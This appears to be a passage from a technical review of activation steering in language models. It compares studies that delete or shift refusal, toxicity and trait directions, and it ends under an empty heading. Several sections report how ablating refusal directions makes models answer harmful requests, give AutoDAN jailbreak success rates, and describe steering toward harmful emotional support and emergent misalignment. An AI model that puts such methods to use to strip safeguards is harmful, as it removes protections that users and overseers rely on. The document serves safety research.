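The comparison also isn't a clean test of k = 55, because Shah and colleagues removed each direction with the single-direction formula instead of using a joint projector. The directions overlap heavily, so if they applied the formula to one direction after another, removing later directions would have partly restored earlier ones.

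Deleting a model's representation of harmfulness may not make the model safer, because it may use the same information to recognise a harmful request as to write a harmful answer. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, deleting a direction that might represent harm made models comply with harmful requests.

Shifts worked better than deletion. Shah and colleagues subtracted the dominant direction and then rescaled the activation to its original length. On Llama, this could raise safe responses to 100%, with a small drop in MMLU score. On Qwen, it reduced harmful responses but didn't eliminate them, and MMLU barely changed. They also tested the shift against AutoDAN, an automated method that keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies. The shift cut AutoDAN's success rate from 94% to 50% on Llama but left it at 100% on Qwen.

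These results don't show how selective the shift is. A model that refused every request would also score 100% for safe responses, and MMLU wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Shifts based on probes of the residual stream did not bring consistent improvement, so the location of the edit also mattered.

### A subspace for toxic language

Wang and colleagues leave language styles, persona traits and instruction-following to future work. To reduce toxic language, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) deleted two directions in GPT-2 medium and ten in each of four larger models, in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*. They edited the weights so that the MLPs in the later layers could no longer write to the subspace spanned by these directions.

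Their method assumes that the embedding of a toxic sentence is the sum of four parts: a part along the average embedding, a toxic part, a part for the context, and noise. A matched non-toxic sentence has the same structure without the toxic part. The method then takes three steps:

1. Subtract each non-toxic embedding from its toxic partner, which cancels the shared context.
2. Project out the average non-toxic embedding, so that the edit can't touch that direction.
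3. Take the first k singular vectors of what remains as the toxic subspace.

Uppaal and colleagues interpreted these vectors in GPT-2 by listing the words that each one makes more likely. The first two corresponded to swear words and insults, and the third and fourth to ordinary topics such as disclaimers and world politics. Deleting four directions instead of two would therefore have removed content unrelated to toxicity.

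They also give a bound on the error in the estimated subspace, proportional to the size of the noise divided by the k-th singular value of the toxic signal. Each added direction is weaker than the last, so this singular value shrinks and the bound loosens as k grows. A larger k can include more of the toxic signal, but it makes it harder to be sure that the subspace contains only that signal.

To choose k, the number of directions, they first estimated the rank statistically, with an upper limit of 10. The estimate was usually two or three and occasionally four or five. They then chose the final value by cross-validation. For the larger models, this value was 10, the upper limit from the first step, so it may not be the true optimum.

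The choice of directions to remove had a large effect in GPT-2. Without the second step, the first singular vector is almost exactly the average embedding, so the deleted subspace includes that average.

| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 48.00 | 29.70 |
| Edit that spares the average embedding | 26.83 | 32.50 |
| Edit that removes the average embedding | 9.91 | 94.89 |

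The last edit gave the lowest toxicity, but it made the model produce mostly nonsense. The average embedding corresponds to punctuation and very common words, which GPT-2 needs to produce any text.

Removing ten directions did little harm to the four larger models, whose average scores on seven tests of general ability changed by between −0.64 and +0.56 points. Uppaal and colleagues changed only what the MLPs write in later layers, so attention could still write to the subspace and anything already there stayed. They also protected the average embedding. Wang and colleagues, who got incoherent text from Qwen at k = 3, removed everything in the subspace throughout the middle third of the network. The damage at a given k can therefore depend on the kind of edit.

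Using singular vectors also made the edit robust to labelling errors. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of its difference vector t, but the singular vectors depend only on the sum of the products ttᵀ, which stays the same. The edit worked about as well when half of the labels were wrong, whereas a difference of means would have largely cancelled out. This robustness applies to deleting a direction but not to shifting along it, because the sign determines which way the shift goes.

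## Searches for several directions that each control a behaviour

Most of the directions described so far came from contrasting prompts, so a poor choice of prompts could produce a poor direction. Researchers can also start with a random direction, measure what an edit along it does, and adjust the direction by gradient descent until the edit does what they want. Such searches can find many directions that control the same behaviour, but an edit may not need to act on all of them.

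### What counts as a refusal direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, require three things of a direction that controls refusal:

- Monotonic scaling: adding more of the direction makes refusal more likely, and subtracting more makes it less likely.
- Surgical ablation: projecting out the direction makes the model answer harmful requests that it previously refused.
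- Unchanged output on harmless prompts: the same deletion leaves the model's ordinary answers as they were.

The search minimises a loss with one term for each requirement. The last term penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much the edit changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts. The difference-of-means formula has no term for side effects.

They ran the search on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

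### Two single directions, different damage

Arditi and colleagues found that deleting the difference-of-means direction did little harm except on TruthfulQA. Wollschläger and colleagues also found harm on TruthfulQA, but deleting the optimised direction caused less of it.

| TruthfulQA score | Unedited | Difference of means deleted | Optimised direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
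| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

On Gemma 2 9B, the loss fell from 8.3 points to 4.4. Across the seven models it fell by 40% on average, though hardly at all on Qwen 2.5 3B. Deleting either direction suppressed refusal about equally well. On Gemma 2 9B, a judge's score for harmful answers rose from 0.3 to 79.1 after deleting the difference of means and to 76.8 after deleting the optimised direction.

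Both edits remove exactly one direction, so the number of directions can't explain the difference in damage. If a study compares a single difference-of-means direction with several directions found by an optimised search, an advantage for the several directions may be due to the search.

On tests of general knowledge, science and school maths, either direction changed most scores by less than two points. The optimised direction sometimes lowered scores more than the difference of means did. On Qwen 2.5 3B, it lowered the science score by 1.2 points and the maths score by 1.7, compared with 0.1 and 0.9 for the difference of means.

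On that model, the researchers also varied the weight of the penalty for side effects. Raising it to 4 reduced the average damage with little loss of control, but at higher weights deleting the direction no longer suppressed refusal effectively. Even a search over single directions therefore involves a trade-off between control and side effects.

### Concept cones

The same researchers then looked for whole regions of directions that meet the requirements. They describe such a region as a concept cone. Given k orthonormal vectors b₁ to bₖ, the cone contains every combination

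r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

For k = 2, this is a quarter of a plane. The coefficients can't be negative because adding −b₁ would push the model away from refusal.

A cone is much smaller than the subspace it spans. Directions with no negative coefficients make up 1/2ᵏ of all directions in the subspace, which is 1 in 32 for k = 5. Deleting a direction has the same effect as deleting its opposite, so a five-dimensional cone covers 1 in 16 of the possible single deletions. A direction such as b₁ − b₂ lies in the subspace but outside the cone, so the definition doesn't require it to control the behaviour.

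The search for a cone adjusts k vectors, b₁ to bₖ, together while keeping them orthogonal. It scores both the vectors and random directions between them. The vectors form the edges of the cone, where performance tends to fail first. To test a finished cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it and deleted each one separately.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the worst directions in a cone became weaker as its dimension grew. In Gemma 2 2B, the drop was large at five dimensions. In the Qwen 2.5 family, this weakening happened at every model size, but more quickly in the smaller models. They suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

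Adding directions worked more reliably than deleting them. Almost every direction still induced refusal when added, even in high-dimensional cones. Joad and colleagues similarly could induce refusal with almost any of their directions but got very uneven results from deleting them.

*From Directions to Cones* (2025) uses the same definition to look for cones that control truthfulness. Its labels come from the model's own yes-or-no answers to simple factual statements.

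### Sufficient alone, or needed together

A cone shows that many directions can each control refusal when edited alone, not that several must be edited together. Two small examples illustrate the difference.

In the first example, a model refuses when x₁ + x₂ is above 4, and a harmful prompt has the activation (3, 3). In the second, a model refuses when either x₁ or x₂ is above 1, and two harmful prompts have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3).

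| What the edit deletes | Model that reads the sum | Model that reads each coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | Sum falls from 6 to 3, no refusal | Still refuses the prompt at (0, 3) |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | Sum falls to 0, no refusal | Refuses both prompts |
| Both coordinates | Sum falls to 0, no refusal | Refuses neither prompt |

For the model that uses the sum, deleting any direction between the two axes ends the refusal, so the model has a two-dimensional cone even though its decision depends on a single direction, (1, 1). The cone exists because an edit only has to bring the signal below the threshold, not remove all of it.

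For the model that reads each coordinate, deleting one direction never works on both prompts. Deleting a direction (c, s) of length 1 leaves 3s² of the first prompt's signal and 3c² of the second's. These add up to 3, so at least one is 1.5 or more, and an edit has to remove both directions to work on both prompts.

The model that reads the sum may also explain why the worst cases get weaker in larger cones. If an activation lies entirely along the direction the model reads, deleting a direction whose cosine with that direction is c leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the signal. The cone's k edges are orthogonal, so their squared cosines with any fixed direction add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is no larger than 1/k. Deleting that edge leaves at least half the signal when k = 2, and at least 80% when k = 5. Real models have many layers, so these figures don't apply to them directly.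 The argument also doesn't involve the number of dimensions d, so it can't explain why larger models support larger cones.

For shifts, finding many effective vectors is even weaker evidence of several mechanisms. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the model's response to a small shift v as linear, with effect Jv for a matrix J that depends on the prompt. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0 on every prompt, then

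J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, as does v plus any multiple of v₀. This gives infinitely many steering vectors that researchers can't tell apart by their effects. Some of them can even be orthogonal. When a behaviour depends only on x₁ + x₂, adding (1, 0) and adding (0, 1) change it equally.

### Why orthogonal directions can affect each other

Finding two orthogonal directions that each suppress refusal does not show that refusal has two separate causes. Deleting a direction v leaves the activation's part along an orthogonal direction r unchanged at the layer of the edit, but later layers compute their outputs from the whole activation, so deleting v can still change the part along r in those layers.

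For example, suppose the activation is (3, 1, 10) and the next layer adds twice the first coordinate to the second, giving (3, 7, 10). If an edit sets the first coordinate to zero before that layer, the result is (0, 1, 10). The edit has reduced the second coordinate from 7 to 1, even though the two axes are at right angles.

Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in real models. They optimised a refusal direction while keeping it orthogonal to the difference of means, then tracked both directions through the layers on 128 harmful prompts. Deleting the optimised direction made activations in later layers point less along the difference of means, and deleting the difference of means similarly made them point less along the optimised direction. The optimised direction's effect on refusal may therefore have come partly from weakening the difference of means.

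They propose a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ satisfy it if, at every layer considered,

- deleting μ leaves the cosine between the activation and λ unchanged, and
- deleting λ leaves the cosine between the activation and μ unchanged.

The condition covers later layers, so it rules out the interaction in the example, where the cosine with the second axis falls from 0.56 to 0.10. The search penalises changes in these cosines over the first 90% of layers, so the directions it finds are only approximately independent.

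With this penalty, the researchers found a refusal direction independent of the difference of means, then another independent of both, and so on. Each direction suppressed refusal clearly more than a random direction did, but later ones had weaker effects. This could mean that a model has few independent refusal directions, or that each new constraint makes the search harder.

The researchers conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. The definition doesn't guarantee this, because two directions can have no effect on each other and still contribute to the same decision. For example, in the model that reads the sum, deleting x₁ doesn't change x₂, but the output depends on the two added together.

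Directions found by optimisation might also work through dormant pathways, as Makelov and colleagues warned. To check for this, the researchers optimised the wording of prompts to weaken the first independent direction, and succeeded. The direction therefore responds to input, which makes a dormant pathway less likely. The result is weaker evidence that the direction causes refusals, because the optimisation also rewarded compliant answers directly.

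### Deleting independent directions together

Deleting several directions at once is a better test of whether they need editing together. Wollschläger and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 2B with the k strongest independent directions. Refusal fell further with each added direction, though directions beyond the fourth had little extra effect. From k = 4, the joint deletion suppressed refusal more than deleting the difference-of-means direction did.

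Deleting several difference-of-means directions, each from a different layer, worked no better than deleting one. So the gain from the independent directions did not come only from deleting more directions.

This is the clearest result on refusal in favour of k directions, but it covers only one small model. Each of the independent directions was also weaker than the difference of means, so the first few had to make up that deficit. The model may use several directions, or it may use one that several imperfect estimates together cover, as in the earlier example of two estimates at 45 degrees.

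Comparing the joint deletion with the best single direction would help to separate these explanations. The researchers instead compared it with the difference of means, which scored slightly below the optimised single direction on this model (78.6 against 79.9). They measured side effects on the benchmarks only for single directions, so the results don't show how the joint deletion at k = 4 affects other abilities.

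Another experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests that directions differ in which prompts they affect. The researchers drew several directions from the model's four-dimensional cone and, for each prompt, counted only the result from the most effective one. For comparison, they randomly sampled the same number of answers using a single optimised direction. The cone did better when the number of draws was small, but with many draws the random variation in the answers mattered more. Choosing one direction for each prompt is different from deleting several at once.

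The searches for these directions all used the same target answers, which the researchers had generated by editing along the difference of means. They acknowledge that this may have kept the searches from finding more distinct mechanisms. They also can't rule out further refusal directions outside the cones.

### Learning one orthogonal vector after another

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, ran a similar search for shifts that reproduce the gains models make in tasks such as maths, science and coding through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They froze the original model and trained steering vectors to make it imitate the improved one. A single fixed vector at each of 16 layers recovered more than 85% of the improvement on most tasks.

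To find out whether these vectors were unique, they trained more sets one at a time, each constrained to be orthogonal to all the earlier sets at every layer. They tested each set alone. On science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. Performance generally declined from one set to the next, but more slowly in larger models.

It would be natural to conclude that the improvement has at least eight dimensions. Cai and colleagues explicitly warn against this, and give a counterexample with two coordinates. Suppose that the ideal shift is (1, 0) for every input, so the target has only one dimension. Suppose also that an error of (e₁, e₂) in the shift costs

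2e₁² + 2e₁e₂ + e₂² = e₁² + (e₁ + e₂)²

The second form shows that the model's output depends on two quantities, x₁ and x₁ + x₂. The ideal shift raises both by 1.

1. With no shift, the error is (−1, 0) and the cost is 2.
2. The first learned vector is (1, 0), which reduces the cost to 0 and recovers everything.
3. The next vector must be orthogonal to the first, so it has the form (0, t). Its error is (−1, t), and its cost is 1 + (t − 1)², which is smallest at t = 1.
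4. The second vector is therefore (0, 1), with a cost of 1. It recovers half of the target by itself.

The second vector works because it raises x₁ + x₂ by the right amount, even though it leaves x₁ unchanged. If the output were equally sensitive to errors in every direction, the best second vector would be zero. A useful second vector can therefore result from the model's uneven sensitivity, even when the target has only one dimension.

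However, the vectors weren't arbitrary products of the training run. When the researchers changed how they trained the improved model or the vectors, each vector resembled the one at the same position in another run's order more than it resembled vectors at other positions.

The learned vectors also lay mostly outside the directions in which activations vary most. On science topics, only 1% to 2% of their squared length was in the span of the top 10% of principal components, compared with about 10% for a random vector. Restricting the vectors to the top 30% of components did not meaningfully improve accuracy. These results are another reason to be cautious about using the leading principal components of activations as steering directions.

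### Main and secondary safety directions

Orthogonal directions can also have different roles in one behaviour. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded activations in Llama 3.1 8B before and after further training to refuse harmful requests, and fitted an affine map from the first set to the second. If W is the matrix of this map, W − I describes how the change in an activation depends on its original value. The singular vectors of W − I are orthogonal directions, ordered by how much they contribute to this change.

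They estimated how many directions the change spanned at each layer by measuring its effective rank, as Shah and colleagues did for their probe directions. With supervised training on labelled examples, the rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the rank kept rising up to the last layer.

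In later layers, the first singular vector predicted refusal about as well as a direction built from contrasting prompts. Lower-ranked singular vectors corresponded to features of a request's wording, such as a hypothetical setting or role-play. The researchers traced how much directions at layer 14 contributed to the main direction at layer 25. The main direction at layer 14 had a relevance score of 0.517, and one linked to role-play scored 0.094. The direction for hypothetical settings scored −0.108, so it worked against refusal.

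Suppressing the main direction at layer 25 removed the refusals the model had learned in this training. Suppressing one minor direction at layer 14 removed only the refusals of one style of prompt. When Pan, Liu and colleagues suppressed most of the minor directions together, the activation's position along the main direction changed and refusals became less common. The tests of representational independence were designed to detect this kind of interaction between orthogonal directions. This interaction suggests that one late direction can control the behaviour even when several earlier ones contribute to it.

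The supervised version is a narrow test because, according to an appendix, its training target is a label, "safe" or "unsafe". Choosing between two labels may have a simpler geometry than writing a refusal.

The researchers also measured perplexity on ordinary instructions, to check for side effects.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| After supervised safety training | 6.59 |
| Main direction at layer 25 suppressed | 7.04 |
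| One minor direction at layer 14 suppressed | 7.32 |
| Most minor directions suppressed | 7.23 |

Suppressing many minor directions did no more damage on this measure than suppressing one. The paper's formula subtracts a scaled copy of each direction. If the scales are fixed, these subtractions add up to a single shift at each layer, so there is no reason to expect the damage to grow with the number of directions.

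## Using a subspace to clean a single steering vector

Researchers can also use a subspace to filter a steering vector before editing the model. They estimate k directions, filter the vector with them, and add the single vector that results. Like any fixed shift, this edit acts along one direction at each layer, so k can affect only which direction that is.

The filter can either keep the part of the vector v that lies in the subspace, giving Pv, or remove that part, giving v − Pv. As k increases, keeping that part changes v less, and not at all when k = d, while removing it changes v more. The best k for one kind of filter therefore can't be inferred from the best k for the other.

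Filtering a difference of means loses EleutherAI's worst-case guarantee, but the filter can use extra information, such as how other concepts vary or which directions the model is most sensitive to.

### Contrastive Covariance Steering

A difference of means includes everything that differs on average between two sets of examples. If most of the examples about fishing happen to be recipes, the vector will also push the model towards recipes. Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), the method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tries to remove such confounds by comparing the target concept with many other concepts:

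1. Average the activations over each prompt, and then over all the prompts for each concept c. This gives a mean μ_c for each concept. The average of these means is the grand mean μ_G.
2. Compute the target's displacement from the grand mean, δ = μ_t − μ_G. An ordinary difference of means would use a single neutral class in place of μ_G.
3. For each concept, compute the scatter matrix S_c, which is the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ. It is large along a direction if the concept's examples vary along it, or if their mean lies far from the grand mean along it.
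4. Subtract the average scatter of the other concepts, multiplied by a weight r, from the target's scatter: A = S_t − r × (average S_c).
5. Take the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. They span the k-dimensional subspace in which the target's scatter most exceeds the weighted scatter of the others.
6. Project the displacement onto this subspace, v = Pδ, and rescale it to length 1.

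The edit then scales v to a fixed fraction of each activation's length and adds it to that activation at one layer. Longer activations move further, but all move in the same direction.

For example, suppose that the first of two coordinates carries the concept, the second carries a topic, and δ = (2, 1). If the target's examples have a variance of 1 along each coordinate and no correlation, then S_t = [[5, 2], [2, 2]]. Suppose also that the other concepts have an average scatter of 1 along the first coordinate and 5 along the second, again with no correlation. With r = 1, A = [[4, 2], [2, −3]], and its leading eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.27).

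At k = 1, the filtered vector moves an activation 0.27 units along the topic for every unit along the concept, compared with 0.5 before filtering. Raising r to 3 lowers the 0.27 to 0.13. At k = 2, the subspace is the whole plane, so the filter removes nothing. The method also depends on the other concepts' examples varying along the topic. If only the target's examples did, A would favour the topic direction instead of penalising it.

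### How well it steers

The experiments with CCS used three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and four benchmarks. AxBench covers 50 concepts, such as fishing or dog training, and combines ratings for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency into a score from 0 to 2. The personality and emotion benchmarks measure how strongly the text expresses a trait, counting only settings where fluency and relevance are both high. The TruthfulQA score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

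| Gemma-2-9B | AxBench | Personality | Emotion | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 | 79.5 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 71.9 |
| Difference of means | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 84.8 |
| CCS, k = 32 and r = 1 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| CCS, k = 32, r tuned | 0.82 | 80.7 | 89.2 | 90.2 |
| CCS, k and r tuned | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 92.2 |

With both settings tuned, CCS beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On AxBench, it scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than the difference of means. Tuning doesn't explain all of CCS's advantage, because with k fixed at 32 and r at 1, it still beat the other methods in 10 of the 12 combinations.

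Prompting the model to work the concept into its answers scored 0.97 to 1.05 on AxBench across the three models, higher than CCS. CCS did better than prompting on the other three benchmarks. Its performance also declined less over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, where the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 93% to 80%, compared with 91% to 71% for prompting. However, about 17% of the steered replies near the end were not fluent, while the prompted replies were fluent throughout.

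CCS's advantage over other steering methods shrinks when the text has to be highly fluent and relevant. On AxBench, CCS raised the score by an average of 404% over no steering, about twice the gain of the next-best method. When the researchers required ratings of at least 1.6 out of 2 for both fluency and relevance, the gains were 91% for CCS and 87% for the next-best method. This second comparison is rough because only 11 concepts met that standard for every method.

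### What the subspace contributes

Cross-validation often chose a small k. Of the 150 combinations of AxBench concept and model, 36 used k = 1 and 94 used k of 4 or less. At k = 1, the filtered vector is the leading eigenvector of A, and the displacement δ only determines its sign. In those 36 cases, the best results came from using a single direction both to estimate the steering vector and to steer the model.

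These choices of k are noisy because each concept had only ten test prompts. For the fishing concept, the procedure chose 16 directions on Llama and Qwen but one on Gemma. The exact value of k also made little difference. On Gemma, using k = 32 for every concept lowered the AxBench score by 0.02. Also fixing r at 1 lowered it by another 0.12. The score therefore depends more on how strongly the method penalises variation in other concepts than on how many directions it keeps.

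Projecting the ordinary difference of means onto the subspace raised AxBench scores by 0.28 to 0.36. Projecting the displacement from the grand mean raised them by only 0.17 to 0.19, because that vector was already better before projection. Changing the reference mean and projecting the vector partly correct the same problem, so some of the gain can be had without the subspace.

The researchers also deliberately added a confound. They sorted the training examples for ten concepts into five topics and built a skewed set in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. They compared the displacement from the grand mean with the CCS vector and with an "oracle" vector from which they had removed the known topic direction.

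| Vector from the skewed set | Cosine with the topic direction | AxBench score | Loss compared with balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprojected displacement | 0.849 | 0.306 | 46% |
| CCS | 0.071 | 0.543 | 12% |
| Topic direction deleted | 0 | 0.583 | not applicable |

This is good evidence that CCS works by improving the estimate of one direction. The confound was a single direction by design, and deleting exactly that direction worked slightly better than CCS. But CCS has the advantage of not needing topic labels.

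### Removing the directions the model is most sensitive to

CCS uses how activations vary. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, instead measure how the model responds to changes in the steering vector. They choose a word that would begin the desired response, such as "I" for refusals that start with "I can't". The loss is the negative log probability that the steered model assigns to this word.

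They then estimate the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector, averaged over 12 prompts. The eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute size are the "sharp" directions, along which the loss curves most. The filter removes the part of the vector along the k sharpest:

v′ = v − Pv

The Hessian's main term depends on how strongly later layers amplify each direction's effect on the next-token scores. A direction can therefore be sharp even if it is only weakly related to the target behaviour.

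A vector's sharp component can strongly affect the output even when it is small. For example, the vector (0.2, 0.98) has 4% of its squared length along the first coordinate. If later layers multiply the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1, the two contribute 2 and 0.98 to the output. In the experiments, 15 sharp directions accounted for 1% to 5% of a vector's squared length, so the filtered vector had a cosine of at least 0.974 with the original. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing this part still cut the vector's effect on next-token probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, by a factor of three to four.

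Azizi and colleagues tested the filter on refusal, sycophancy and positive sentiment in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The filtered vector did better than the original difference of means in all 25 combinations of task, model and layer. They varied k in two of these combinations.

In Qwen, removing one direction raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 44% to 90%, and removing five or more raised it to 94–96%. Nearly all of the gain came from the first direction. The main tests used 50 responses per condition, so the gap between 90% and 96% is only three responses, and the other directions may have added nothing.

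Much of this gain made up for a loss caused by the original vector, which was meant to strengthen refusal but weakened it. Without steering, Qwen refused 78% of the requests. Reversing the vector's sign raised the steered rate only to 68%, so the wrong sign wasn't the only problem.

EleutherAI's guarantee against such a reversal may not have applied here, because the vector came from just 20 pairs of examples and a strong shift can push later layers outside the range where they respond roughly linearly.

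A better single direction can make the filter unnecessary. Azizi and colleagues also tested the refusal direction from Arditi and colleagues' method, which had a cosine similarity of only 0.01 with their own vector on Qwen. This direction reached 100% refusal without filtering. Their own unfiltered vector scored 92% in this comparison instead of 44%, so the benefit of filtering depends heavily on the experimental setup.

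On sycophancy in Llama, the filter worked best at k = 5, with an honesty score of 0.765. At k = 25 the score was 0.698, below that of the unfiltered vector. Removing more directions also removes more of the parts of the vector that help. Even the best score only matched that of the model without steering, so the filter only reversed the drop in honesty that the original vector had caused.

Filtering also reduced one side effect of steering, the refusal of harmless prompts. On 100 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, Qwen refused 4% without steering, 16% with the original vector and 11% with the filtered one. At twice the steering strength, it fully refused 53% of them with the original vector and 6% with the filtered one.

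Sharp directions are largely different from the directions along which activations vary most. On Qwen, the 15 sharpest directions overlapped with the top 15 principal components of activations on ordinary text about as little as two random subspaces would. Removing those principal components from a sentiment vector made its effect slightly negative (−0.021), while removing the sharp directions left it slightly positive (0.006).

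### Keeping only the directions of high variance

Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, do nearly the opposite and keep the part of each vector that lies along high-variance directions. They wanted models that reliably give harmful emotional support so they could test protective measures against them. This required adding vectors for up to eight traits at once, such as minimising distress or reinforcing paranoia, each at the layer where it worked best. Adding the vectors unfiltered made the text incoherent.

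To filter the trait vectors, they recorded activations for 500 prompts at each layer, took the first k singular vectors, and projected each trait vector onto the subspace these span. They reason that the part of a trait vector outside this subspace pushes activations into regions the model doesn't normally use.

They tried values of k from 4 to 256 at several steering strengths, along with the full vectors. A judge rated trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100. Unsteered Llama-3.1-8B scored 15 for trait expression and 90 for coherence.

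The highest trait score at acceptable coherence doesn't reveal the best k, because projection shortens a vector and the method doesn't restore its length. A small k therefore also means a weaker push. It is more informative to compare settings that produced about the same trait score:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Strength | Trait expression | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32 | 2.5 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| k = 64 | 2.0 | 42.9 | 59.9 |
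| k = 128 | 1.5 | 43.6 | 69.3 |
| Full vectors | 1.0 | 42.5 | 4.8 |

Among the filtered vectors, a larger k gave more coherent text for the same amount of control. The pattern was similar on Qwen3-14B, where coherence was 47 at k = 64, 58 at k = 128 and 81 at k = 256, with trait scores of 39 to 41. A small subspace seems to discard useful parts of the vectors, so steering has to be stronger to compensate, which damages the text. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the three models, there was no clear pattern, with trait scores of 43 to 45 and coherence of 45 to 51 across k = 8, 32 and 128.

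The full vectors look much worse than the filtered ones, but Chia and colleagues tested them only at strengths of 1 and above, which were too high. At a strength of 1.5, Llama's coherence was close to zero and the trait score fell back to 15. At a lower strength, such as 0.4, the full vectors might have matched the filtered ones. The results show that projection prevents collapse at a given strength, but not that it works better than using the full vectors at a lower strength.

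### Rank at a fixed vector length

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* avoids this problem by keeping the vector's length the same at every k. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on narrow unsafe data, such as insecure code, to behave harmfully in unrelated areas. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations on the same prompts. They added this average difference to the original model at four layers and counted how many of 313 harmful requests it answered harmfully and coherently.

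| Directions used to build the vector | Harmful, coherent answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 7.0% |
| 5 | 8.6% |
| 7 | 9.9% |
| 10 | 13.4% |
| 15 | 13.1% |

The edit adds one vector of the same length at each layer in every row, so the increase comes from a better choice of direction, not a larger edit. The same method applied to a model trained on secure code produced no harmful answers with the full vector, so not every vector of this kind has this effect.

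The researchers conclude that the harmful effect is approximately low-rank because it levels off at k = 10. But it levels off well below the effect of the unfiltered vector, which they report as 23.3% in one place and 33.6% in another at the same settings. The first 10 or 15 directions therefore recover only about 40% to 60% of the full effect, so the unfiltered vector worked best in this experiment.

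The 0% result at k = 1 shows only that the first principal direction was a poor choice. It doesn't show that harmful behaviour needs more than one direction, because the unfiltered vector is also a single direction at each layer. CCS often worked best with one eigenvector, but it ranks directions by how much the target's scatter exceeds that of other concepts. Ranking them by variance alone can put the useful part of a steering vector much further down the list, so a filter that ranks this way needs a larger k to keep it.

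## Edits that depend on the input

Some changes require moving different activations in different directions. A steering vector can't do this, however carefully researchers filter it. Deletions and resets can do it in a limited way, and several newer edits do it more flexibly.

### A change that no fixed vector can make

Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, and an edit should move each day to the next. If pⱼ is the position of day j, the edit must shift that day by sⱼ = pⱼ₊₁ − pⱼ.

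The seven shifts form a closed loop, so they add up to zero. The fixed vector w with the smallest total squared error Σ‖sⱼ − w‖² is their average, which is also zero, so the best fixed shift makes no change.

Rotating the plane by 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4, moves every day to the right place. If the columns of U are two orthonormal vectors that span the plane, m is the circle's centre and R is the 2 × 2 rotation matrix, the edit is

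h′ = h + U(R − I)Uᵀ(h − m)

Unlike a fixed shift, the rotation depends on the input and acts along two directions. The task needs both directions (k = 2). The seven shifts spread evenly around the plane, so an edit along only one line would leave half of the squared error, even if it moved each day by its own ideal amount.

### Weekday circles in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found circles like this for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The paper then tested whether models use these circles to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

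Their edit works as follows:

1. Take the top five principal components of the activations at the day's token, and fit a linear probe that maps them to the day's point on a circle.
2. Replace that point with the point for another day.
3. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, so that the model can't read the original day from somewhere else.

In early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day, and it usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. When Engels and colleagues moved the point off the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle. Because the edit resets the point to a labelled position, it shows that two directions can represent the day, but not that the model itself rotates the point.

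At least one model seems not to do arithmetic with months on a circle of months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Patching activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. The model stores the sum on other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues could change the answer by setting the angles on these circles, but had to make the radii ten times larger.

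They also used distributed alignment search to find subspaces that carry the day or month into this calculation. The best subspaces had eight dimensions, the largest size tried for these tasks. Two directions may therefore be enough to set a day at the day's own token but not to control every later step.

### Moving partway around the circle

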